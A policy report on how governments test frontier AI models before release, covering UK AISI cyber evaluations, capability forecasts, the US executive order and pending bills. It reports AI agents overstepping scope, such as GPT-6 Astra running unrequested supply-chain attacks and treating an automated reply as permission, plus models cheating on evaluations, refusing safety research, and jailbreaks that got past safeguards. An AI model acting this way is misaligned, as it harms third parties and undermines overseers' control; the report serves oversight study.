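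AISI stresses in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. The network had automated defences but no security staff, real users or cloud services. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended, though no login credentials. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but weak evidence that they could get inside or stay unnoticed.

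*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reports that the model scored 100 per cent on individual network-attack tasks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that its score for evading detection rose only from 51 to 52 per cent. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That last finding seems to conflict with the Zero Energy result, but the two organisations used different targets and "hardened" has no standard meaning.

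### Attacks that nobody requested

A capable model might also do damage on its own initiative. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, UK AISI gave it security work in a full simulation and recorded whether it attacked software outside the permitted scope. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

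OpenAI's filters for cyber requests were off during the test. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but the model still occasionally attacked others, often after asking for permission. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

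The AI Security Institute's main doubt is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. This could bias the result either way, since a model might behave better if it suspects a test or worse if it concludes that nobody can get hurt. However, the institute had already seen similar conduct with real targets. In July 2026, during routine cyber testing, its agents took 19 actions outside the permitted scope, some directed at real people and organisations. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The tests were meant to measure something else, and the institute admitted that it had not anticipated the extent or severity of the actions, as quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

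In OpenAI's own tests of browsing and office work, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. In the model's documentation, OpenAI also described a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from its coding tool Codex, and said the new model was better at staying within its authorised scope. Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may be careful with a customer's files but reckless when trying to break into a difficult target. But an official who had read only OpenAI's account would have expected the newer model to overstep less. This is one of the clearest published cases of a government test providing information that was missing from the developer's report.

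Other tests for misbehaviour have found less. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research when acting as coding assistants at an AI company. The researchers confirmed no sabotage, but the unreleased model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to help with the research, which hinders the work but is at least visible to staff.

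### Biology and chemistry

The UK AI Security Institute compares models with people who hold doctorates or have equivalent professional experience. These experts scored 38 per cent on the institute's own biology questions and 48 per cent on its chemistry questions. The institute found that models had far surpassed the experts in biology and were catching up quickly in chemistry.

A model that can answer exam questions cannot necessarily guide somebody through laboratory work, so the institute also tests whether models can write procedures and work out why an experiment failed. By the end of 2025, models were helping people without specialist training succeed at laboratory work previously beyond them, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the British science department (DSIT). For a health ministry, this is more worrying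 than the exam scores because these people would otherwise have failed, but it does not show that they could make a weapon.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's best-known published evaluations concern Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without an agreement. An early one, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and criticised their censorship. Cost and adoption matter to trade policy but are little guide to whether a model could help an attacker.

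Later evaluations, such as the one behind CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, are more useful for judging warning time. UK AISI reported that when it and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, the model trailed the leading closed American models in cybersecurity, but it called the assessment preliminary. An American agency has an interest in finding that American models lead, so a joint test with another government and independent estimates such as Epoch AI's make the finding more credible.

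### Repairs that followed government tests

The best-documented repair was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI had early access to the product, which helped its staff understand the design, and then attacked the finished system after its release in July 2025. CAISI found two new security flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker take over the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

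CAISI at first thought the flaws were harmless because of other protections, but it later found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. The case shows that a company can repair a specific fault quickly, but early access had not kept the faulty product from reaching customers. OpenAI also worked with UK AISI on safeguards against biological misuse and said that their joint attacks on the safeguards had made them stronger.

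Anthropic described a larger repair the same month. Government testers had found a universal (general-purpose) jailbreak that the company's usual detection missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack, not just that example. It did not say how long this took.

Both accounts come from companies that benefit from appearing cooperative, but UK AISI's measurements offer some independent support. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The institute still broke every system it tested, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from government findings and how much the companies would have achieved alone.

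Testing a model just before launch leaves less time to fix problems. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported OpenAI's response that customers received the model with stricter safeguards and that wider access required additional security review.

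### Fitting a doubling time

To make forecasts, a government needs results from a series of models measured on the same scale. UK AISI uses the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It timed real experts on over a third of its short cyber tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It then calculates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

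Suppose the horizon doubles every d months. If it starts at H₀, then after t months it is

**H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)**

Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d

The slope of the line is 1/d. To find d, the institute fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. With only two models the calculation is simple. If the horizon grew from 16 to 64 minutes in ten months, it doubled twice, so d is five months.

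Setting t to 12 gives the growth in a year, 2^(12/d). In November 2025 UK AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, and in February 2026 it estimated 4.7:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2^(12/8) = 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 4.7 months | 2^(12/4.7) = 5.9 times | 34 times |

After two years, the second forecast is more than four times the first, so a seemingly small revision of the doubling time can make a plan obsolete.

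The same curve gives a rough idea of what open-weight models can do. If they follow it L months behind and task length doubles every d months, the leading closed models can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long. With UK AISI's estimate of the lag, 4 to 7 months, and a doubling time of 4.7 months, that is between 1.8 and 2.8 times as long. This assumes that both groups improve at the same rate, but the institute also found that the lag was shrinking, which suggests that open-weight models have been improving faster.

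UK AISI described its curve as an imperfect model, not a prediction. The tasks cover only some of the skills a real attacker needs, and the estimate depends on how much computation testers allow. The institute has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and cheating can distort scores.

### How the forecasts have fared

| Forecast | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 8 months | November 2025 | UK AISI cut the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026 |
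| Horizon doubles every 4.7 months | February 2026 | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the trend by May |
| No model released in 2026 will solve Zero Energy | 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it |
| Open-weight models will match the Zero Energy result during 2027 | December 2026 | Not yet known |
| AI-powered malware will very probably feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028 | November 2026 | Not yet known |

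In the three cases with an outcome, progress was faster than the institute had expected. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quoted the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reported the institute as saying that cyber abilities had exceeded its forecasts even though it kept raising those forecasts throughout 2026.

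The three forecasting mistakes concern a few models from two companies over about a year, so they are not independent and do not by themselves justify making the next forecast steeper. UK AISI said in May that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The institute's tests could not settle the matter either. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five, and with the sixth once testers removed the limit on computation. Scores this high show that the horizon is long, but not how long. Zero Energy was supposed to make scores informative again for several months, but the first Astra models the institute tested on it succeeded in every completed run.

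### What a government could have prepared

Each forecast implied a different deadline. Take an official who knew in September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the model's horizon was 16 minutes, and who wanted to know when models would handle eight-hour cyber tasks. Eight hours is 480 minutes, or 30 times as long, and

log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 doublings

| Basis | Time needed | Expected date |
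|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months | 4.9 × 8 = 39 months | Around the end of 2028 |
| Doubling every 4.7 months | 4.9 × 4.7 = 23 months | Late summer 2027 |
| UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview | About 8 months | May 2026 |

With 39 months, a ministry could replace its old computers through the ordinary budget and train people to run the new ones. With 23 months, it would have to replace the most exposed systems first and find emergency money for them. With eight months, it would be mostly limited to steps its present staff and equipment allow, such as installing updates faster, protecting administrators' accounts, testing backups and disconnecting what it cannot defend.

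The public also learned of the faster trend later than officials did. The science department published the eight-month estimate in December 2025. UK AISI nearly halved it internally in February but did not publish the new figure until May, so a hospital relying on the government's published estimate would have used an outdated figure for about three months. A government can avoid this kind of delay by publishing revisions promptly, which requires no better access to models.

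After the Zero Energy test, the British government moved faster. The prime minister received the results before they were published on 1 December. The same day, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the new models change the risks for every organisation. The agency told organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date, fix weaknesses in exposed systems within hours instead of days, and take old systems offline if they cannot monitor or update them. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

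Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new. A ministry that had followed it in 2025 would have been equally prepared for all three dates in the table, so the exact doubling time matters less for basic security. The forecast matters more for expensive work that takes years, because officials have to justify starting it before any damage has occurred.

Recent attacks suggest that many organisations had not done basic security work. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 and found that the weaknesses they exploited were not new. On 27 November Britain's Department for Work and Pensions announced disruption to its online services, which it later attributed to a cyberattack. The prime minister said the attack appeared to have involved AI, although the investigation was not finished.

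OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models trail it by 4 to 7 months, they will match it between early January and early April 2027, which is consistent with the NCSC's expectation. On that estimate, organisations had one to four months to prepare after publication on 1 December. The estimate could be too early or too late, because the 4-to-7-month lag comes from easier tests.

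### Forecasting without private access

A government that tested only released models would have drawn much the same curve. A month of early access adds the newest point a month sooner, and with a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon grows by about 16 per cent in that month. The November forecast had a far larger error, since it implied less than half the yearly growth that the February estimate did.

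The strongest objection to testing only public products is that some models, such as Mythos Preview, never go on general sale. Two AISI analyses show how much omitting a model changes the estimated doubling time. In AISI's own data from before Mythos Preview, leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In its analysis of METR's time horizons for software engineering, the doubling time was 4 months with Mythos Preview and 4.2 months without it, or growth of 8 and 7.2 times a year. GPT-5.5, which customers could buy, also exceeded the old trend, so officials without private access would still have seen a departure from it.

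They would have had more trouble testing a public model with safeguards, because its refusals would have made the curve reflect its filters rather than its capabilities. For tracking the trend, however, access to a version without safeguards is almost as useful a week after release as a month before.

Outside researchers can partly assess a model from published evidence. Epoch AI compiled the public evidence on Mythos Preview to judge whether Anthropic had exaggerated, after sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did equally well on several cyber benchmarks without causing a catastrophe. But some of that evidence was public only because institutes with private access had published their results.

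Private access would help forecasting more if governments received several versions of a model during training. The improvement in Mythos Preview between April and May shows how much one model can change, and a series of such versions would give a government more data points before the final version appeared. The developer still has those data first. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal tests over the previous few days, the company could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. That was almost four weeks before the model's release and nearly four months before UK AISI published the Zero Energy result.

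## The United States: a voluntary 30-day window and proposals to make it binding

When OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, no federal law required it to let officials examine the model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, only invites developers to do so. Some members of Congress want to make this mandatory. The administration had already found in June that it could use a different law to take a model off the market.

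### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the scheme. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects classified networks. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

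The departments had to develop a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The director of the NSA designates models after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other War Department officials. The Commerce Department is not on that list, although its testers at CAISI have their own agreements with developers.

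The departments also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners. The order's text on the White House website counts the 30 days back from the date the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Press reports often count back from public release instead, as did the White House's own summary of the order, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

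The difference can amount to a month. Suppose a company plans to release a model to partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. Under the order's wording, the government could get access from 30 January, 61 days before the public. Under the summary's wording, it might have to wait until 2 March. Thirty days is the maximum under either wording, so a company that gives the NSA access for only two days would still be taking part.

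Section 3 ends with the clause that rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, but the clause limits only that section. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies hold under other laws. It also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misclassified its model cannot rely on the order to sue.

The window in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Politico published that draft on 22 May, according to Craig McDonogh, a consultant cited in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). He says Trump had been due to sign it but held off after objections from the industry, including from the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI.

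The 60 days dropped from the window would have made a practical difference to testers. UK AISI's full programme of tests takes at least 23 to 28 working days. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, and 90 contain about 64. The NSA may need less time because it tests only cyber skills, but 30 days still leave little time for a company to fix a fault and for testers to check the fix.

Developers feared that a long review would erode their lead. If open-weight rivals trail by four to seven months and a company has to sit idle during a 90-day review, it loses about 43% to 75% of that lead. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order.

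### One model's path through the scheme

Suppose an American company is finishing a closed model called Kestrel, and its engineers have seen it find serious flaws in widely used software. As in the example above, the company plans to release the model to partners on 1 March and to everybody on 1 April. If the company cooperates throughout, Kestrel might go through the following steps. The first two dates in these steps are arbitrary because the order sets no timetable for them.

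| Date | Step | How the company can decline |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The company asks whether Kestrel is a covered frontier model | It never asks |
| 18 January | The NSA runs its benchmark and the director designates Kestrel | It withdraws the model before the tests finish |
| 30 January | The government's 30 days begin | It refuses access or offers fewer days |
| February | The company and officials choose the partners | It chooses them alone, or does without partners |
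| 20 February | The NSA reports a dangerous ability and suggests repairs | It leaves the model as it is |
| 1 March | Partners receive Kestrel | It goes ahead even if officials want more time |
| 1 April | Public release | It goes ahead even if officials want more time |

The government loses most if the company never asks. Without the model, the NSA cannot run its benchmark, so Kestrel is not designated and the later steps do not begin. The company might still be acting in good faith, since the threshold is secret and its engineers can only guess whether Kestrel exceeds it. Officials could test the model as customers from 1 April, but by then anyone else could be using it too.

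If the company declines only at the end, the government still has what it has learned about the model. Suppose the NSA finds that Kestrel can break into the control systems of power stations. The agency can warn the operators and ask the company to strengthen its filters or wait, but the order gives it no way to make the company do either.

Companies may find it harder to decline in practice than on paper. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the administration was running a system of soft compliance. Once the White House decides that a model threatens national security, she said, the company has no real room to refuse. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 supports her view. At the government's request, the company limited the first release in late June to a few partners, and officials approved the partners one by one,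 高 reported. The framework meant to govern such choices did not yet exist.

### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic had even less choice. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export licences, issued a directive barring foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The restrictions lasted until 30 June.

*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the directive as an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without making a public rule. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, which would explain why the directive covered Anthropic's own employees. Mills called the directive the first direct use of export controls on model weights. That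 description is not quite accurate, because Fable 5's customers send requests to a server and never receive the weights.

Section 3 lets officials examine a model but not hold it back, while an export directive restricts a model without giving officials access to test it. Together they come close to the licensing that the order disclaims. They still fall short of it because export law does not cover a product that only Americans use. But a company selling access over the internet can hardly check every customer's nationality, so a ban on foreign users became a ban on all users.

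The case also affects what other companies will show the government. Anthropic had let American and British government testers attack its safeguards for weeks before the launch, but this cooperation did not protect it. Other developers might conclude that they should show officials more to avoid surprising them later. They might equally conclude that anything they show the NSA could reach the Commerce Department. A rule against passing findings to other agencies would prevent that. The order requires rules on how the government may use and disclose what it learns, but the public cannot see whether the framework includes such a ban.

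Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before its 4 August meeting with the industry. They asked for the criteria officials use to judge models, questioned the grounds for the export restrictions, and complained that companies faced shifting, improvised instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic were also unhappy with reviews they considered inconsistent, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026).

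The administration may have had a good reason to act fast. A jailbreak of a model with strong cyber capabilities would be dangerous as soon as someone found it, and holding a hearing first could delay action by weeks. But the Commerce Department's letter did not describe the danger, so outsiders have only Anthropic's claim that the danger was minor.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed that the departments had finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House did not publish it.

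Accounts differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. Constantin wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, published on the day of the meeting, said those three and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be true if the final text differed from the draft. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, and pointed out that companies without a briefing would have to decide whether to join without being able to read the terms.

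Representatives of more than ten companies came to the White House on 4 August. Officials told them that the scheme would cover only closed models, at least for now. It was unclear afterwards whether the text was final, because participants had discussed another meeting to settle details. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, shared leadership of the scheme with the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce.

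The exemption covers open-weight models, for which early access is the only warning a government gets. Dario Amodei had wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

There is still a case for exempting open-weight models. Chinese developers have no reason to join the review, so American officials have little hope of seeing their models early, though officials can download the models after release. If only American open-weight developers joined, the review might simply slow them down. The news agency AFP said competition with China was the likely motive for the exemption, in a story The Standard published as *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. But some American companies also publish weights, and a voluntary preview of their models would have required little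 of the government.

The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported, and it does not appear to have done so since. In October its AI task force adopted a charter, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The public still does not know:

- which version of a model a developer is supposed to hand over
- how long the NSA may keep what it learns, and for what purposes it may use it
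- who has the last word if the company and the officials disagree about a partner
- what officials do after a worrying result
- which companies have joined

Which version of a model the NSA tests matters a good deal, because a model with its safeguards on could fall below the threshold simply by refusing tasks.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump ordered the executive branch that same day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.) Meta and Nvidia develop open models, so the accord includes some companies whose models the August framework leaves out.

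Each company promises four layers of control, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor will assess it, and an independent committee of the board will make sure the company fixes any problems. The controls are also meant to keep models from hacking into systems, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

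Under the accord, the auditors report to the board committee and the government gets no copy, so directors learn more about their own company but officials do not. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. The companies also aim to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place, and to hold the first meeting of the board committee, by 31 January 2027, CNA reported. Auditors could therefore start work a month before the standards they are to audit against are in place.

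The accord's text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". A statute could keep the same four layers and also send the auditor's report to a regulator, which would increase government visibility much more than the accord does.

### Bills that would compel a review

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a binding version of section 3. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to each covered model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk reported that the reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks, so the bill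 addresses dangers that the executive order leaves out.

The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. In general, the company could then deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the company could deploy the model anyway. Gottheimer says the aim is not to stop AI or stifle innovation, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

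The deadline protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it also means that an overworked agency approves models by default. How likely that is depends on the number of reviews in progress at once:

**N = c × r/g**

The average number of reviews in progress equals the number of companies times the length of a review, divided by the time between one company's releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks apart. If five companies each released a covered model every 70 days, the NSA would have on average 5 × 30/70 = 2.1 reviews in progress, or 5 × 60/70 = 4.3 if it extended every review to 60 days. A large agency could manage two to four teams of specialists, provided that companies do not all release in the same month. The load would rise steeply if "substantial modification" included every minor update. The Commerce Department, which would write the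 regulations, would also have to specify when the 30 days start. If the period began before the NSA had a working copy, a company could use up some of it by responding slowly.

Under the FRONTIER Act, independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would examine AI models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would require companies to be able to shut down their advanced systems. This would help in an emergency but give officials little information about a new model beforehand.

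Anthropic has shown members of Congress its own draft bill, which builds on a policy framework it published in June. That framework covered developers of very large models only if they had more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Under the draft bill, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists.

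Stopping a model would be difficult. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then the Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

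| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since June 2026 | In House committees | In House committee | Private draft |
| Examiner | NSA, up to 30 days | NSA, 30 days, extendable by 30 | Organisations with a Commerce licence | Evaluators on a Commerce register |
| Developer's participation | Voluntary | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
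| Power to stop a model | None | Release waits for NSA's recommendations, unless NSA misses its deadline | Commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |

The events of June show how far Anthropic's draft differs from current practice. If the jailbreak exposed a few minor, already known flaws, as Anthropic said, it would not come near the draft's $1 billion threshold. If the draft became law, and if courts treated an export directive as a suspension, the Commerce Department would need a judge's order to repeat what it did by letter. Anthropic would benefit from such a rule, as would any company that feared an arbitrary order. A judge is the only decision-maker in these proposals who does not answer to the president.

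Getting a judge's decision takes time, however, and the delay matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. The evidence may also be classified. An NSA finding that a model could carry out a particular attack, for example, would be hard to argue over in open court.

The two camps disagree most directly about who should do the testing. Gottheimer argues that private evaluators can help developers but do not have the capacity or the security clearances to replace the government. He is probably right about tests that involve secret weapons information. But an outside evaluator can spend months inside a company and examine its practices as well as its finished model. A law could require both, with evaluators doing the routine work and the NSA running the classified tests.

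Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Government visibility would then depend on whether the federal reports were at least as detailed as the state reports they replaced.

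In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Eleven other AI bills had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. According to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*, ten lawmakers from both parties wrote to House leaders that voluntary self-reporting was not enough, and noted that OpenAI had been unaware of its agents' attack on Hugging Face for a week. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

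### Secrecy, favour and the NSA's two roles

The best-developed complaint about the order is that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this objection and adds that no outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous. Three departments share the work on the benchmark, but "such a determination", which the order assigns to the director, could refer to the threshold, to individual models, or to both.

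The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, assess the standard. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not take money from the developers whose models they would examine. Their assessments would help against technical errors but would do less against political pressure, because the centres work under contract to the Department of War, the NSA's parent department.

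There is good reason to keep the benchmark's questions secret, and perhaps its threshold, because publishing them would show developers how to stay just below the threshold and show attackers which skills the government worries about. That reason does not extend to the framework, which is unclassified and describes procedure. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, complained that the country still has no "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating the security of frontier models. In his view, a voluntary scheme that covers only closed models leaves a handful of companies to bear the uncertainty.

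Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. Early access to a model like Mythos 5 is worth money, because a security firm that has it can find and fix flaws a month before its competitors and advertise that it did. Yet the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities only as examples of organisations that agencies should help to obtain defensive tools. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

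Anthropic picked the first recipients of Mythos Preview by itself. Developers are not neutral in making this choice, because a company has strong reason to prefer its big customers. Joint selection could be fairer if the government and the developer each had to give reasons for their choices.

Officials could use the same discretion to punish a company. Nobody has shown that they did so in June, and the limits on GPT-5.6 later that month suggest that Anthropic was not their only target. But an administration that publishes neither its criteria nor its evidence cannot easily dispel the suspicion. The president appoints the NSA's director and can remove him, and two of the officials he must consult work in the White House. The American AI Security Act would give companies a deadline and a fixed procedure, but it would leave the same agency in charge. Only Anthropic's draft puts the final decision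 outside the executive branch, and it does so only in the rare case that the government wants to stop a model.

The NSA has a further conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for breaking in. During a 30-day test, its staff might learn of a flaw in software that both American hospitals and a foreign army use. Telling the software's maker would protect the hospitals but give up a way into the army's computers. A developer may also not want its unreleased model used for espionage.

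The order only partly addresses this. It places use and nondisclosure requirements on access, and it sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes. It does not require the NSA to share what it finds while testing a model. A simple rule could require staff to use the model only for evaluation and to report every new flaw to the clearinghouse. The unpublished framework may already contain such a rule.

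The NSA has experience attacking networks, so its analysts know which capabilities would have changed the outcome of a real operation. An agency without that experience would be a worse judge of cyber capabilities, which is the best argument for giving the NSA the job despite its conflict of interest. CAISI is more independent of the intelligence agencies but has far fewer staff, and the White House has reportedly arranged to bring in three of CAISI's senior officials.

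Any part of the scheme can also end quickly. A developer can stop cooperating before its next release, and a president can revoke an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's. Cairncross defends the voluntary approach by arguing that binding regulation would strangle the industry and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it came into force. That is a fair objection to writing test questions or capability thresholds into a statute. It is a much weaker objection to a law that only requires developers to hand over the model, since the NSA could still change its benchmark every week.

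## Access in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The European Union already has a binding law of the kind Cairncross opposes. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents about a general-purpose model, test the model, restrict it in Europe and fine its developer. British testers often see models earlier than the Commission does, but only because companies agree to it. China makes companies complete a security assessment before they open a chatbot to the public, although most of that assessment concerns forbidden content.

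### Europe's talks about Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the AI Act's duties for model developers had applied for eight months, but the Commission could not yet enforce them, so European officials needed Anthropic's agreement to get access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that they held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about the model without getting it. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, described good exchanges and said it was too early to speculate about access. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested the model, Regnier avoided the question, so people outside the talks cannot tell whether Anthropic refused.

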